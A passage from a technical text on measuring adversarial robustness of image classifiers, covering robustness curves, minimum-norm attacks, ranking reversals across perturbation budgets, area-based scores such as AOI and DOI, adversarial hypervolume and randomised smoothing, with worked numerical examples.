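The weights are hard to know, and they can decide which model scores higher. If 10% of attacks on C6 and C9 use ℓ1 and the rest are split equally between ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the expected accuracy is 59.0% for C6 and 46.7% for C9. If 60% use ℓ1, it is 30.6% for C6 and 43.2% for C9. Attackers can also respond to the choice of model. Once they learn that C6 is weak under ℓ1, those who can switch to ℓ1 will, and the original weights will no longer apply.

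## Measuring accuracy across perturbation sizes

A robustness curve plots a model's robust accuracy against the perturbation budget ε. A score at 8/255 alone doesn't show how accurate the model would be at 4/255 or 16/255, and a model that leads at one budget can trail at another. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed replacing single-budget scores with such curves. It plots the error rate, so its curves rise as ε increases, while the accuracy curves used here fall.

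### From distances to a curve

Let d(xᵢ) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify image xᵢ, or zero if the model already misclassifies the unaltered image. The image is robust at every budget smaller than d(xᵢ) and at no other, so

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{d(xᵢ) > ε}

Suppose five images have smallest harmful perturbations of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14 pixel levels, where one level is 1/255. The curve then passes through these points:

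| Budget in levels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust accuracy | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The curve starts at clean accuracy and can never rise, because a larger budget only adds to the perturbations an attacker can use. It crosses 50% at the median distance, which is five levels here. Some papers report only this median.

Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which counts changed predictions instead of errors. A model that gives every image the same label has a perfect margin curve, since no perturbation changes its prediction. The margin curve is therefore of little use without the clean accuracy.

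### Two ways to measure it

Evaluators can plot accuracy against perturbation size ε by running a fixed-budget attack, such as PGD or AutoAttack, at several values of ε and connecting the results. Alternatively, they can run a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each image. Accuracy at each ε is then the share of images for which the smallest such perturbation it finds is larger than ε. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024) points out that this method produces the whole curve in one run instead of several.

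Dong, Fu and colleagues used both methods in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020). For the fixed-budget attacks, they ran a binary search on each image. If an attack succeeds at 16 levels, the next is run at 8; if that fails, the next is run at 12, and so on. Five attacks narrow a range of 32 levels down to one. The search assumes that an attack that fails at one budget would also fail at every smaller one, which is not always true of FGSM. In the earlier example, FGSM succeeded with a budget of 0.08 but overshot and failed with 0.1, so a binary search that began at 0.1 would move to larger budgets and miss the success at 0.08.

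The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), from Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, adjusts the budget while it runs. It starts at the original image with a budget of zero. Each iteration changes the budget, then takes one gradient step and projects the result onto the new budget, as PGD does. The budget changes according to what the attack has found so far:

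- If no perturbation has worked yet, FMN estimates the distance to the nearest error. It divides the true class's lead over the strongest wrong class by the size of the gradient, and adds the result to the size of the current perturbation.
- If the current perturbation works, FMN shrinks the budget by a small percentage, and never lets it exceed the smallest success so far.
- If an earlier perturbation worked but the current one doesn't, FMN enlarges the budget by a small percentage.

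For an ℓ∞ budget, the estimate in the first case uses the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The estimate is exact on a linear model, so FMN would immediately set the budget for the earlier linear classifier to the true threshold of about 0.086. On a neural network the estimate is rough, and the other two rules correct it. Suppose the true minimum is 6 levels, the attack first succeeds at 8, and each change is 5%. The budget shrinks to 7.6, 7.2, 6.9, 6.5, 6.2 and 5.9, where the attack fails, and then grows again. The percentage shrinks during the run, so the budget settles close to the smallest size that works.

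### Errors and costs

A minimum-norm attack can miss the smallest perturbation but cannot report one that is too small, provided that the perturbation it returns really fools the model. The measured curve is therefore an upper bound on the true one at every ε. Pintor and colleagues show how far off it can be when the settings are poor. They attacked the CIFAR-10 network of Carmon and colleagues with FMN and two older attacks, FAB and one by Brendel and Bethge. They first chose the best of several runs for each image, then used one setting for all images:

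| Attack | Median ℓ∞ distance, best run per image | Median ℓ∞ distance, one setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FMN | 0.040 | 0.042 |
| FAB | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| Brendel and Bethge | 0.041 | 0.054 |

With one setting, the last attack would show accuracy falling to 50% at a perturbation size of nearly 14 levels, although FMN reduced it to 50% at about 10.

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with PGD on two undefended ImageNet networks, at one budget in each of three norms and with 1,000 queries per image. FMN did at least as well in all six comparisons. In one, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0004 (about a tenth of a pixel level), FMN made the network misclassify 55.2% of the images, compared with 51.0% for PGD. FMN's advantage was smaller on robust networks. They say it is only competitive with other minimum-norm attacks under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the images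 limit it.

Scionis and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026 between their ensembles of minimum-norm attacks and AutoAttack. They ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per model and joined the points with straight lines. Over the whole curve, the largest ℓ∞ ensemble came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known result on 10 of 13 models, though at 8/255 or 4/255 alone it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five. The straight lines may have made AutoAttack look slightly weaker than it was, because they lie above the curve wherever it flattens out as it falls.

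Measuring accuracy at ten perturbation budgets with AutoAttack takes many queries, and the number grows roughly in line with the model's accuracy. For a network whose accuracy averages 45% over the ten budgets, the query counts of Scionis and colleagues imply about 4,500 queries per image at each budget, or 45,000 in total. The largest ensemble has a limit of 12,000 queries for the whole curve.

Evaluators can also stop testing a new model early. More queries can only lower a measured accuracy curve, so if the new model's curve after 4,000 queries lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, the new model is less robust. Scionis and colleagues give C9 and C6 as an example under ℓ∞. The rule assumes that the established model's curve is accurate. If that model's gradients are masked, its true curve could be much lower, and the new model might be more robust.

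The two methods also differ in how a failed attack shows up. On a grid of budgets, a rising curve is a sign that the attack has failed somewhere. A curve computed from distances cannot rise, however poor the attack, because an image that counts as broken at one budget counts as broken at all larger ones. A failed minimum-norm attack is more likely to produce a curve that falls too slowly or never reaches zero. Carlini and colleagues advise extending the horizontal axis until the attack succeeds on every image, which makes such failures visible.

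### Rankings at 1, 4 and 8 levels

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) surveyed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single budget, five for a handful, and only five for many. Of those last five, three studied randomised smoothing, a certification method that produces a distance for each image anyway, a fourth derived a theoretical error bound, and only one measured a full curve with attacks.

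To find out whether this mattered, Risse and colleagues measured the curves of published CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the share of test images that each network misclassifies under ℓ∞ attacks, so lower is better:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Training with a provable error bound | 43% | 57% | 73% |
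| Margin training with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Margin training for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Margin training pushes the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, away from the training images. Among the four robust methods, adversarial training with PGD is best at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255, while training with a provable bound rises from third to first. Researchers who tested only at 1/255 would recommend a different method from those who tested only at 4/255, and both budgets are within the range commonly used for CIFAR-10.

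Adversarial training comes last at 8/255 by only one percentage point, but its reversal against the provable method is large. It is 5 points ahead at 1/255, 11 behind at 4/255 and 19 behind at 8/255. The networks have only two convolutional layers, and even the best misclassifies most images at 4/255. The attack was PGD with a software library's default settings, so the true errors may be higher. The table is good evidence that rankings can change within the usual range of perturbation sizes, but weaker evidence about which training method is best.

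Dong and colleagues found a similar reversal in a larger comparison of 15 attacks and 16 defended or standard models, half for CIFAR-10 and half for ImageNet. Two of the CIFAR-10 models were the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues and a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean and perturbed images. Under BIM at 8/255, the TRADES network kept 56.8% accuracy and the PGD-trained network 48.3%. The TRADES network also had the larger median distance, 0.037 against 0.030. It was still ahead at ε = 0.05 but behind at 0.15, which is about 38 levels and nearly five times the usual budget. Neither the accuracy at 8/255 nor the median distance would reveal this change.

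Dong and colleagues also found that rankings can change with the number of attack steps at a fixed perturbation budget ε. Since more steps only improve the estimate of robust accuracy, such a change means the shorter attack was too weak to compare the two models. When the ranking changes with ε instead, it can reflect a real difference between the models.

### Why a few budgets are not enough

Testing at three or four budgets instead of one doesn't remove the problem. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite sets of budgets with no value in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier has lower error at every budget in the first set and the other has lower error at every budget in the second.

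Their construction puts the data on a line. Suppose classifier A should win at budgets of 1 and 3, and classifier B at 2 and 4. Both predict the first class to the left of their boundary and the second class to the right. A has its boundary at +4 and B at −4. There are seven data points:

- Three points of the first class: one at −4.5 and two at −6.5.
- Four points of the second class: two at 5.5 and two at 7.5.

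Both classifiers label all seven correctly. The first-class points lie close to B's boundary but more than 8 away from A's, so within these budgets they can cause errors only for B. The second-class points can cause errors only for A, for the same reason. The number of correct answers under attack is then:

| Budget | A | B | More robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | A |
| 2 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 | B |
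| 3 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | A |
| 4 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | B |

Each classifier has its own group of vulnerable points, so moving one group changes only that classifier's curve. Adding more points alternately on the two sides makes the curves cross as many times as required.

An evaluator who tested only at budgets 1 and 3 would conclude that A is more robust, and tests at other budgets where A is more accurate would seem to confirm this. The proof uses data arranged to produce such cases, so it shows only that they exist. Measured curves usually cross far less often.

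Which of two classifiers is more robust can also depend on the norm, even if both are linear. Göpfert and colleagues proved that changing the norm only stretches or compresses a linear classifier's curve, but the amount depends on the weights, so it differs between classifiers. For example, suppose a classifier with weights (3, 4) gives an image a score of 0.35, and another with weights (5, 0) gives it 0.30. The smallest harmful perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 0.35/7 = 0.05 for the first and 0.30/5 = 0.06 for the second. In ℓ2, the sizes are 0.35/5 = 0.07 and 0.30/5 = 0.06. On this image, the second classifier is therefore more robust under ℓ∞, and the first is more robust under ℓ2. Risse and colleagues give an example in which the curves of two linear classifiers cross in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞.

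For neural networks, the curves for different norms can have different shapes. In one of Göpfert and colleagues' examples, a curved boundary lies at the same ℓ2 distance from every data point, so the ℓ2 curve drops from full accuracy to zero at a single budget. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves go down in steps.

### How much recent rankings change

Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes. Across these sizes, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under ℓ∞.

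One of the ten budgets is the usual one, and the other nine come from percentiles of the distances at which the models begin to misclassify images. The rankings therefore cover budgets at which the models still classify most images correctly through to budgets at which they classify few correctly, whether or not an attacker could plausibly use them. Near zero, the ranking is nearly the same as the ranking by clean accuracy, while at the largest budgets it can depend on a handful of images that are still classified correctly.

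Counting the places models move in the ranking also makes the changes look larger than they are, because many of the models have similar accuracy. At the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, six of the CIFAR-10 models score between 64.2% and 67.3%, so the lowest of them could rise five places by gaining little more than three points on the others. Also, 12 of the 20 models had adversarial training only against ℓ∞ perturbations, so the ℓ2 ranking mostly compares models on a norm they weren't trained for.

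Some large accuracy gaps between models still reverse at larger perturbation budgets. At the usual ℓ2 budget, a CIFAR-10 model called C19 has 71.1% accuracy and C9, the model trained on three norms, has 58.9%. At larger budgets, C9 is more accurate than C19.

Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of models whose order changes beyond the usual budget. Both are ImageNet models, with 53.9% and 45.2% accuracy at 4/255. Most changes in the ℓ∞ rankings must therefore happen at smaller budgets. This is expected, because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so a standard network leads at ε = 0 and robust networks overtake it as the budget grows. In *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Liang and colleagues suggest that the well-known trade-off between clean and robust accuracy may only reflect that the models are most robust at different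 values of ε.

At least for these models, the ℓ∞ ranking at 8/255 predicts the ranking at larger budgets fairly well, but is less reliable for smaller ones. TRADES and the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues are an exception, since they swap ranks well beyond 8/255.

### Where the usual budgets came from

A crossing matters only if it happens at a budget that someone cares about, and the usual budgets are little help in identifying one. Risse and colleagues knew of no stated reasons for these budgets. Three years later, Liang and colleagues looked for a rigorous justification of the ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 (about 8/255) and found none. They suspect the choice is purely empirical. RobustBench's rationale is that no perturbation within the budget should change an image's true label, but Liang and colleagues reply that the same rationale would support other values too. *Solving adversarial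 examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still uses 8/255 as the most common setting for CIFAR images.

A perturbation budget chosen without measuring the smallest harmful distances can be too large to be informative. Liang and colleagues examined a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.5 in a perceptual distance, which compares images by the features another network extracts from them. They found a harmful perturbation much smaller than 0.5 for all 85 images they tried. Robust accuracy at 0.5 is zero on such images, and it would also be zero for a second network whose smallest harmful distances were half as large. Liang and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest harmful distance for each image, which also identifies the images on which a model is weakest.

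The data set an upper limit on ε. If two images from different classes are a distance D apart, the image halfway between them is within D/2 of both. The classifier can give this halfway image only one label, so it must fail on one of the two originals at a budget of D/2. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between classes in several datasets, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it, in levels |
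| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.88 | 112 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 34 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.27 | 34 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 9 |

The conflict becomes unavoidable at half the distance, not at the full distance as they state. The usual MNIST budget of 0.3, or 76.5/255, is below this limit, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is well below it. On the traffic signs, 8/255 is just below the limit and the MNIST budget would be far above it, so a budget that is reasonable for one dataset can be impossible to meet on another.

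The limit is loose. It comes from the closest pair of images in each dataset, and a classifier could fail on one image of that pair and still be robust on all the others. It also depends on the assumption that an image keeps its label until it is halfway to a real image of another class, but people may stop recognizing the original object much sooner.

### When people no longer see the original class

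The definition of an adversarial example assumes that the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested this assumption on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. Their best network kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, which was also the top RobustBench score in April 2026. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can interpret images, then classified the 2,629 images the network had misclassified.

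The team counted an image as valid if two of the four people gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were no longer valid. In 39% of those, the image seemed to show an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

If people classified all 7,371 remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately extrapolated how robust accuracy grows with model size and data, and predicted a limit that was also close to 90%. On this evidence, a score of 100% at 8/255 is not a sensible goal.

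Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the 727 images from the test, which raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 7,371/9,273 = 79.49%. This is reasonable for describing one network but awkward for a shared benchmark. The network got all the removed images wrong, so removing them can only raise its accuracy. Attacks on another network would produce different perturbations, so different images might no longer match their labels. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that perturbations fool people more easily if the attacked network is robust. A fixed perturbation budget may therefore become less suitable as networks improve.

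The human part of the study was small, and its participants knew the research. Later evidence supports the same conclusion but is no stronger. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience that looked at images altered by up to 8/255, chose from a short list of classes, and agreed with the attacker's target label. The note is mainly a reminder to check that attacks stay within the perturbation budget. An earlier attack had reduced a defence to almost zero accuracy, but it used perturbations well above 8/255. Within that limit, the defence kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in a preliminary test.

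People notice a perturbation at smaller budgets than those at which they can no longer identify what the image shows. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), most viewers could tell that an image had been altered at 4/255 and above, and more than 80% could at 8/255. The paper concludes that 8/255 may be too conspicuous for a successful attack and that smaller perturbations are the greater risk, since people can't see why the model failed. This matters where a person checks the images, because otherwise an attacker has no reason to keep the change invisible.

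For CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, these findings make the part of the curve up to 8/255 the most important. Some images already lose their original class at 8/255, and a larger budget can only increase their number. The reversals that Risse and colleagues found between 1/255 and 8/255 therefore matter more than the one between TRADES and the PGD-trained network, which appears only at budgets where many images may no longer show their original class. But no single norm will mark the limit exactly because, as Göpfert and colleagues point out, how easily people notice a change depends on the image.

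### The case for one agreed budget

One agreed budget makes results comparable. If one paper reports accuracy at 4/255 and another at 8/255, their figures can't be ranked. Risse and colleagues observe that when two models' accuracy curves cross, a free choice of budget can make either model look better. They use this to argue for reporting curves, but it is also a reason to fix the budget in advance, so that nobody can pick the one that favours their own model. A claim about one budget is also easy to test. Carlini and colleagues ask attackers to stay within the limits stated for a defence, so those limits must be stated before the defence is tested.

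The other advantage is that a fixed-budget attack can use all its computation at the one perturbation size being tested. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that producing curves for large models and datasets takes a great deal of computation.

When researchers agree on a budget, they may train for it. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two networks trained at ε = 0.1, one on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST, change slope at about 0.1. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary just beyond the tested distance. The networks would then score well at 0.1 but have little protection at 0.11, and researchers could detect this only by measuring accuracy at neighbouring budgets.

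Evaluators can publish a curve and still report accuracy at the agreed budget, because the curve includes it. The computation required is also less of an obstacle than it was in 2020. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model that Scionis and colleagues tested under ℓ2, AutoAttack used 7,566 queries per image for one point. The 12,000 queries needed for the whole curve are about 1.6 times as many. The ratio is much higher for weak models, but a short run is often enough to rule those out. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger at the usual budget, so evaluators can run it there and use a minimum-norm attack for the rest of the curve.

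## Averaging over perturbation sizes

Evaluators often reduce a robustness curve to one number by averaging accuracy over several perturbation budgets. The result depends on which budgets they include. Suppose two models have these accuracies under attack:

| Budget in levels of 1/255 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
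| Model B | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Over the first four budgets, both models average 60%. If the evaluator adds 10/255 and 12/255, the means become 40% for A and 50% for B. Both curves are level between 6/255 and 8/255, so at 7/255 A's accuracy is 60% and B's is 30%. If the evaluator adds only that budget to the first four, A's mean stays at 60% and B's drops to 54%. The choice of budgets can therefore produce a tie, a lead for B or a lead for A from the same two curves.

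With J budgets on the grid, and ρ(ε) for the robust accuracy at budget ε, the mean is

grid mean = (1/J) ρ(ε₁) + (1/J) ρ(ε₂) + … + (1/J) ρ(ε_J)

Averaging over a grid of J budgets gives each one a weight of 1/J and every other budget a weight of zero, so choosing a grid means choosing weights. The mean is the expected accuracy against an attacker whose budget is equally likely to be any value on the grid, which few evaluators would defend as a description of real attackers.

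The grid also has to be the same for every model. Scionis and colleagues use percentile budgets, which differ from model to model. That is sensible for drawing curves, but a mean over such a grid would be almost useless for comparing models, because accuracy at the budget where 30% of the images have failed is 70% for fragile and robust models alike.

### The area under the curve

Integrating over all budgets up to a limit E avoids the choice of individual grid points. The result has a simple interpretation. Let dᵢ again be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify image i. At budgets below dᵢ the image counts as 1 towards the curve, and from dᵢ onwards it counts as 0. Its contribution to the area is a rectangle of height 1 whose width is dᵢ or E, whichever is smaller. Averaging over the N images gives

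∫₀ᴱ ρ(ε) dε = (1/N) Σᵢ min(E, dᵢ)

For the five earlier images, with distances of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14 levels, the area up to E = 8 is (0 + 2 + 5 + 8 + 8)/5 = 4.6 levels. Up to E = 16, it is 30/5 = 6 levels. Dividing each area by its E gives average accuracies of 57.5% and 37.5%.

Because the area is a mean of distances, a few very robust images can outweigh many fragile ones. Suppose network P first fails at a distance of 4 levels on each of 100 images, while network Q first fails at 1 level on 90 of the images and at 40 levels on the other 10. With no limit on the budget, Q has the larger area, at (90 + 400)/100 = 4.9 levels compared with 4 for P. But at a budget of 2 levels, P classifies every image correctly and Q classifies only 10 of the 100 correctly.

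The limit E caps how much each very robust image can contribute. With E = 8, each of Q's ten robust images contributes 8 levels instead of 40, so Q's area falls to 1.7 while P's stays at 4. The two networks tie at E = 31, and Q ranks first at any larger E.

Some early work on adversarial perturbations, such as *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), used the mean distance itself as the measure of robustness. This is the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's prediction. Fawzi et al. wanted a measure that would expose classifiers that are accurate for a poor reason. In their example, small images contain either a vertical or a horizontal line, and those with vertical lines are slightly brighter. A linear classifier can label every image correctly from the total brightness alone. Its mean distance is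 √d · a, where d is the number of pixels and a is the brightness offset. With 25 pixels and an offset of 0.01, that is only 0.05.

Fawzi and colleagues also noted the opposite case, a constant classifier (one label for every input), which is perfectly robust by their measure. Like the margin curve, that measure ignores the true labels. The area under a robust accuracy curve does account for them, since a misclassified image has a distance of zero, but a constant classifier can still score well. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that always answers "cat" is right on a tenth of the test images under any perturbation. If E is the full pixel range of 255 levels, the area under its curve is 25.5 levels, more than twice that of a network that fails at an average of 12 levels.

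With E = 8, the constant classifier's area is 0.8 levels. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD at 8 levels, so its measured area up to that budget is at least 0.458 × 8 ≈ 3.7 levels.

A limit also lets the mean include images on which the attack fails, by counting their distance as E. The attack returns no distance for these images, and leaving them out would remove the most robust ones.

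### Area scores for attacks and defences

The area can measure the strength of an attack as well as the robustness of a model. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, used it to compare attacks on the same model, where a smaller area means a stronger attack. Scionis and colleagues call it the Area Under the Robustness Evaluation Curve (AUREC). For attack a on model f it is

AUREC(a, f) = ∫₀^ε_min ρₐ(ε) dε

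The limit ε_min is the budget at which the attack frontier reaches zero. The attack frontier is the curve that results from keeping, for each image, the smallest distance any attack in the pool found. ε_min is therefore that distance for the model's most robust image.

Cinà and colleagues warn that raw areas from different models are not comparable, because the models start from different clean accuracies. They therefore rescale the area to a score between 0 and 1, which Scionis and colleagues call the Attack Optimality Index (AOI):

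AOI(a, f) = (ρ(0) · ε_min − AUREC(a, f)) / (ρ(0) · ε_min − AUREC(a\*, f))

Here ρ(0) is the clean accuracy and a\* is the attack frontier. The product ρ(0) · ε_min is the area that would remain if an attack broke no images. An attack that breaks no images within the limit therefore scores 0, and one that matches the frontier on every image scores 1.

If the best distances in the pool for the same five images are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14 levels, the clean accuracy is 80% and ε_min is 14, so their product is 11.2. The frontier's area is 6. An attack that finds distances of 0, 2, 6, 10 and 20 levels has an area of (0 + 2 + 6 + 10 + 14)/5 = 6.4, since the limit caps the last distance at 14. Its AOI is (11.2 − 6.4)/(11.2 − 6) = 92%.

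Scores in practice are closer to 100%, and small differences can matter. On one ImageNet model under ℓ2, AutoAttack had an AOI of 93.7% and Scionis and colleagues' largest ensemble had 98.4%. The accuracies measured by the two attacks at the usual budget also differed most on this model, by almost five points. Averaging AOI over models hides such cases. AutoAttack's mean over the 13 ℓ2 models not used to design the ensemble was 97.1%, but its individual scores ranged from 93.7% to almost 100%.

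The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) applies the same idea to models. For each image, Scionis and colleagues take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves. These distances define the defence frontier, an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real model for that image. The index is a ratio of two areas:

DOI(f) = AUREC(f) / AUREC(defence frontier)

Both areas extend to the budget at which the defence frontier reaches zero. No model in the pool has a distance above that budget on any image, so the limit truncates none of the distances. By the area identity, DOI is the model's mean distance divided by the frontier's mean distance. DOI ranks models in the same order as mean distance does, and a few very robust images can also dominate it.

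Suppose three images have distances of 2, 8 and 5 levels on model F, and 6, 3 and 5 on model G. The frontier is 6, 8 and 5, which totals 19, so F scores 15/19 = 79% and G scores 14/19 = 74%. Adding a model H with distances of 1, 1 and 29 raises the frontier's total to 43 and changes the scores to 35% for F, 33% for G and 72% for H. H ranks first even though it is the most fragile model on two of the three images.

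Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the index depends on the pool of models and on the strength of the attacks. In the example, adding H more than halved the scores of F and G but did not change their order. New models can change the scores of the old ones but not their order, because every score in a pool has the same denominator. Stronger attacks can change both the scores and the order.

Higher query limits can even raise a model's score. Under ℓ0, the DOI of C9, the CIFAR-10 model trained on three norms, rose from 60.8% to 64.6% when the query limit increased from 4,000 to 12,000. More queries can only shrink C9's distances, so the frontier's distances must have shrunk by a larger proportion. Six of the eight rankings (four norms on two datasets) kept the same order at all three query limits, which Scionis and colleagues describe as empirical stability, not a guarantee.

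The gain from DOI is that a ranking no longer depends on a reference budget. This can make a large difference, as four of the CIFAR-10 models show under ℓ2:

| Model | Norms used in training | Accuracy at 0.5 | DOI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 77.1% | 82.0% |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | 70.3% | 59.5% |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 62.2% | 73.9% |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% | 60.4% |

C19 scores 8 points higher than C8 at the usual budget but 14 points lower on the index. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the model with the highest accuracy at 4/255 (54.1%) ranks fourth by DOI, with 75.0%, while a model with 54.0% accuracy ranks first, with 83.9%.

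C8 must be more robust than C19 at some budgets other than 0.5, but a reader can't tell from the two DOI scores whether those budgets are smaller or larger. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area has the same limitation, and they advise choosing between models by the part of the curve that matters for the intended use.

DOI also replaces the choice of budget with equal weights on all budgets from zero to the distance of the most robust image on the most robust model. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, some images already lose their original class at 8/255, so part of the area comes from budgets at which a prediction that differs from the original label may be correct. An evaluator who considers those budgets irrelevant could stop the integral at 8/255, but that would bring back the reference budget.

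### Adversarial hypervolume

In *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024) average the model's confidence instead of its accuracy. For each image and budget, they look for the perturbation that leaves the smallest margin, which is the probability of the true class minus that of the most probable wrong class. If the model misclassifies the perturbed image, the margin counts as zero. The adversarial hypervolume is the area under the curve of margin against budget, averaged over images. They estimate it from ten equally spaced budgets up to 8/255 for ℓ∞, rescaled so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

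They intended the score to separate models with similar robust accuracy, and to register small gains from weak defences. These are some of their ℓ∞ results on CIFAR-10, with networks labelled by the researchers who trained them:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Hypervolume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | 92.44% | 72.35% | 0.429 |
| Rade and colleagues | 86.86% | 57.71% | 0.364 |
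| Guo and colleagues | 90.15% | 54.70% | 0.462 |
| Guo and colleagues, no synthetic data | 86.60% | 40.84% | 0.563 |

The last two networks share a training method, but one also learned from images made by a generative model. Leaving those images out lowered robust accuracy by almost 14 points and clean accuracy by 3.6, but raised the hypervolume by 0.1. Guo and colleagues suggest that the network became overconfident and conclude that evaluators need both measures.

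Overconfidence can raise the hypervolume without any change in robustness. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a score one point higher than the other. The probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, so the margin is 0.46. Multiplying all the network's scores by five raises the margin to 0.99 but changes no predictions. As the factor grows, the margin approaches 1 wherever the network is robust, and the hypervolume approaches its upper limit, the average robust accuracy over the range of budgets. The hypervolume is therefore the ordinary area score with a deduction for low confidence, and a low value can mean either low robustness or low confidence.

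Hypervolume is a poor basis for comparing different teams' networks. Wang and colleagues' network is almost 18 points more accurate at 8/255 than Guo and colleagues' network, and also more accurate on clean images, but it has a lower hypervolume. The score is more useful for studying how one network's confidence declines as the perturbation budget grows.

### Randomised smoothing

An attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, while a certified radius gives a lower bound, because the model's prediction provably does not change within that radius. Randomised smoothing is the most common way to obtain a certified radius for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses.

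Smoothing turns any classifier into a new one. It makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability that the original classifier gives a noisy copy this label. If p_A is above one half, the smoothed classifier's prediction is the same everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

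R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, 1.28 for 0.9 and 2.33 for 0.99. With σ = 0.5, a p_A of 0.9 therefore gives a certified radius of 0.64.

A perturbation δ shifts all the noisy copies by a distance of ‖δ‖. The proof uses the worst case for this shift among classifiers with the same p_A, which is a classifier with a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. Its probability of returning the original label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R.

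Evaluators can't compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it from N noisy copies of the input. They use a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α. The usual settings are N = 100,000 and α = 0.001. Even if all N copies get the same label, the bound is α^(1/N), which is less than 1. The largest radius that sampling can certify is therefore about 3.8σ with 100,000 copies and 1.8σ with 200.

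Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet within a radius of 0.5, 37% within 1.0 and 12% within 3.0, choosing the best σ for each radius. A perturbation of size 1.0 can change a thousand pixel values by 8 levels each, or a single value by the full range.

The average certified radius (ACR) summarizes such results as the mean of R over the test images, with a radius of zero for each image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) point out in *MACER* that the ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, which is the area identity with no limit E. Their training method, MACER, enlarges the certified radii directly. Its loss does this only for images that the classifier already gets right, and only up to a chosen radius, whereas the ACR has no cap.

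### The case against the average certified radius

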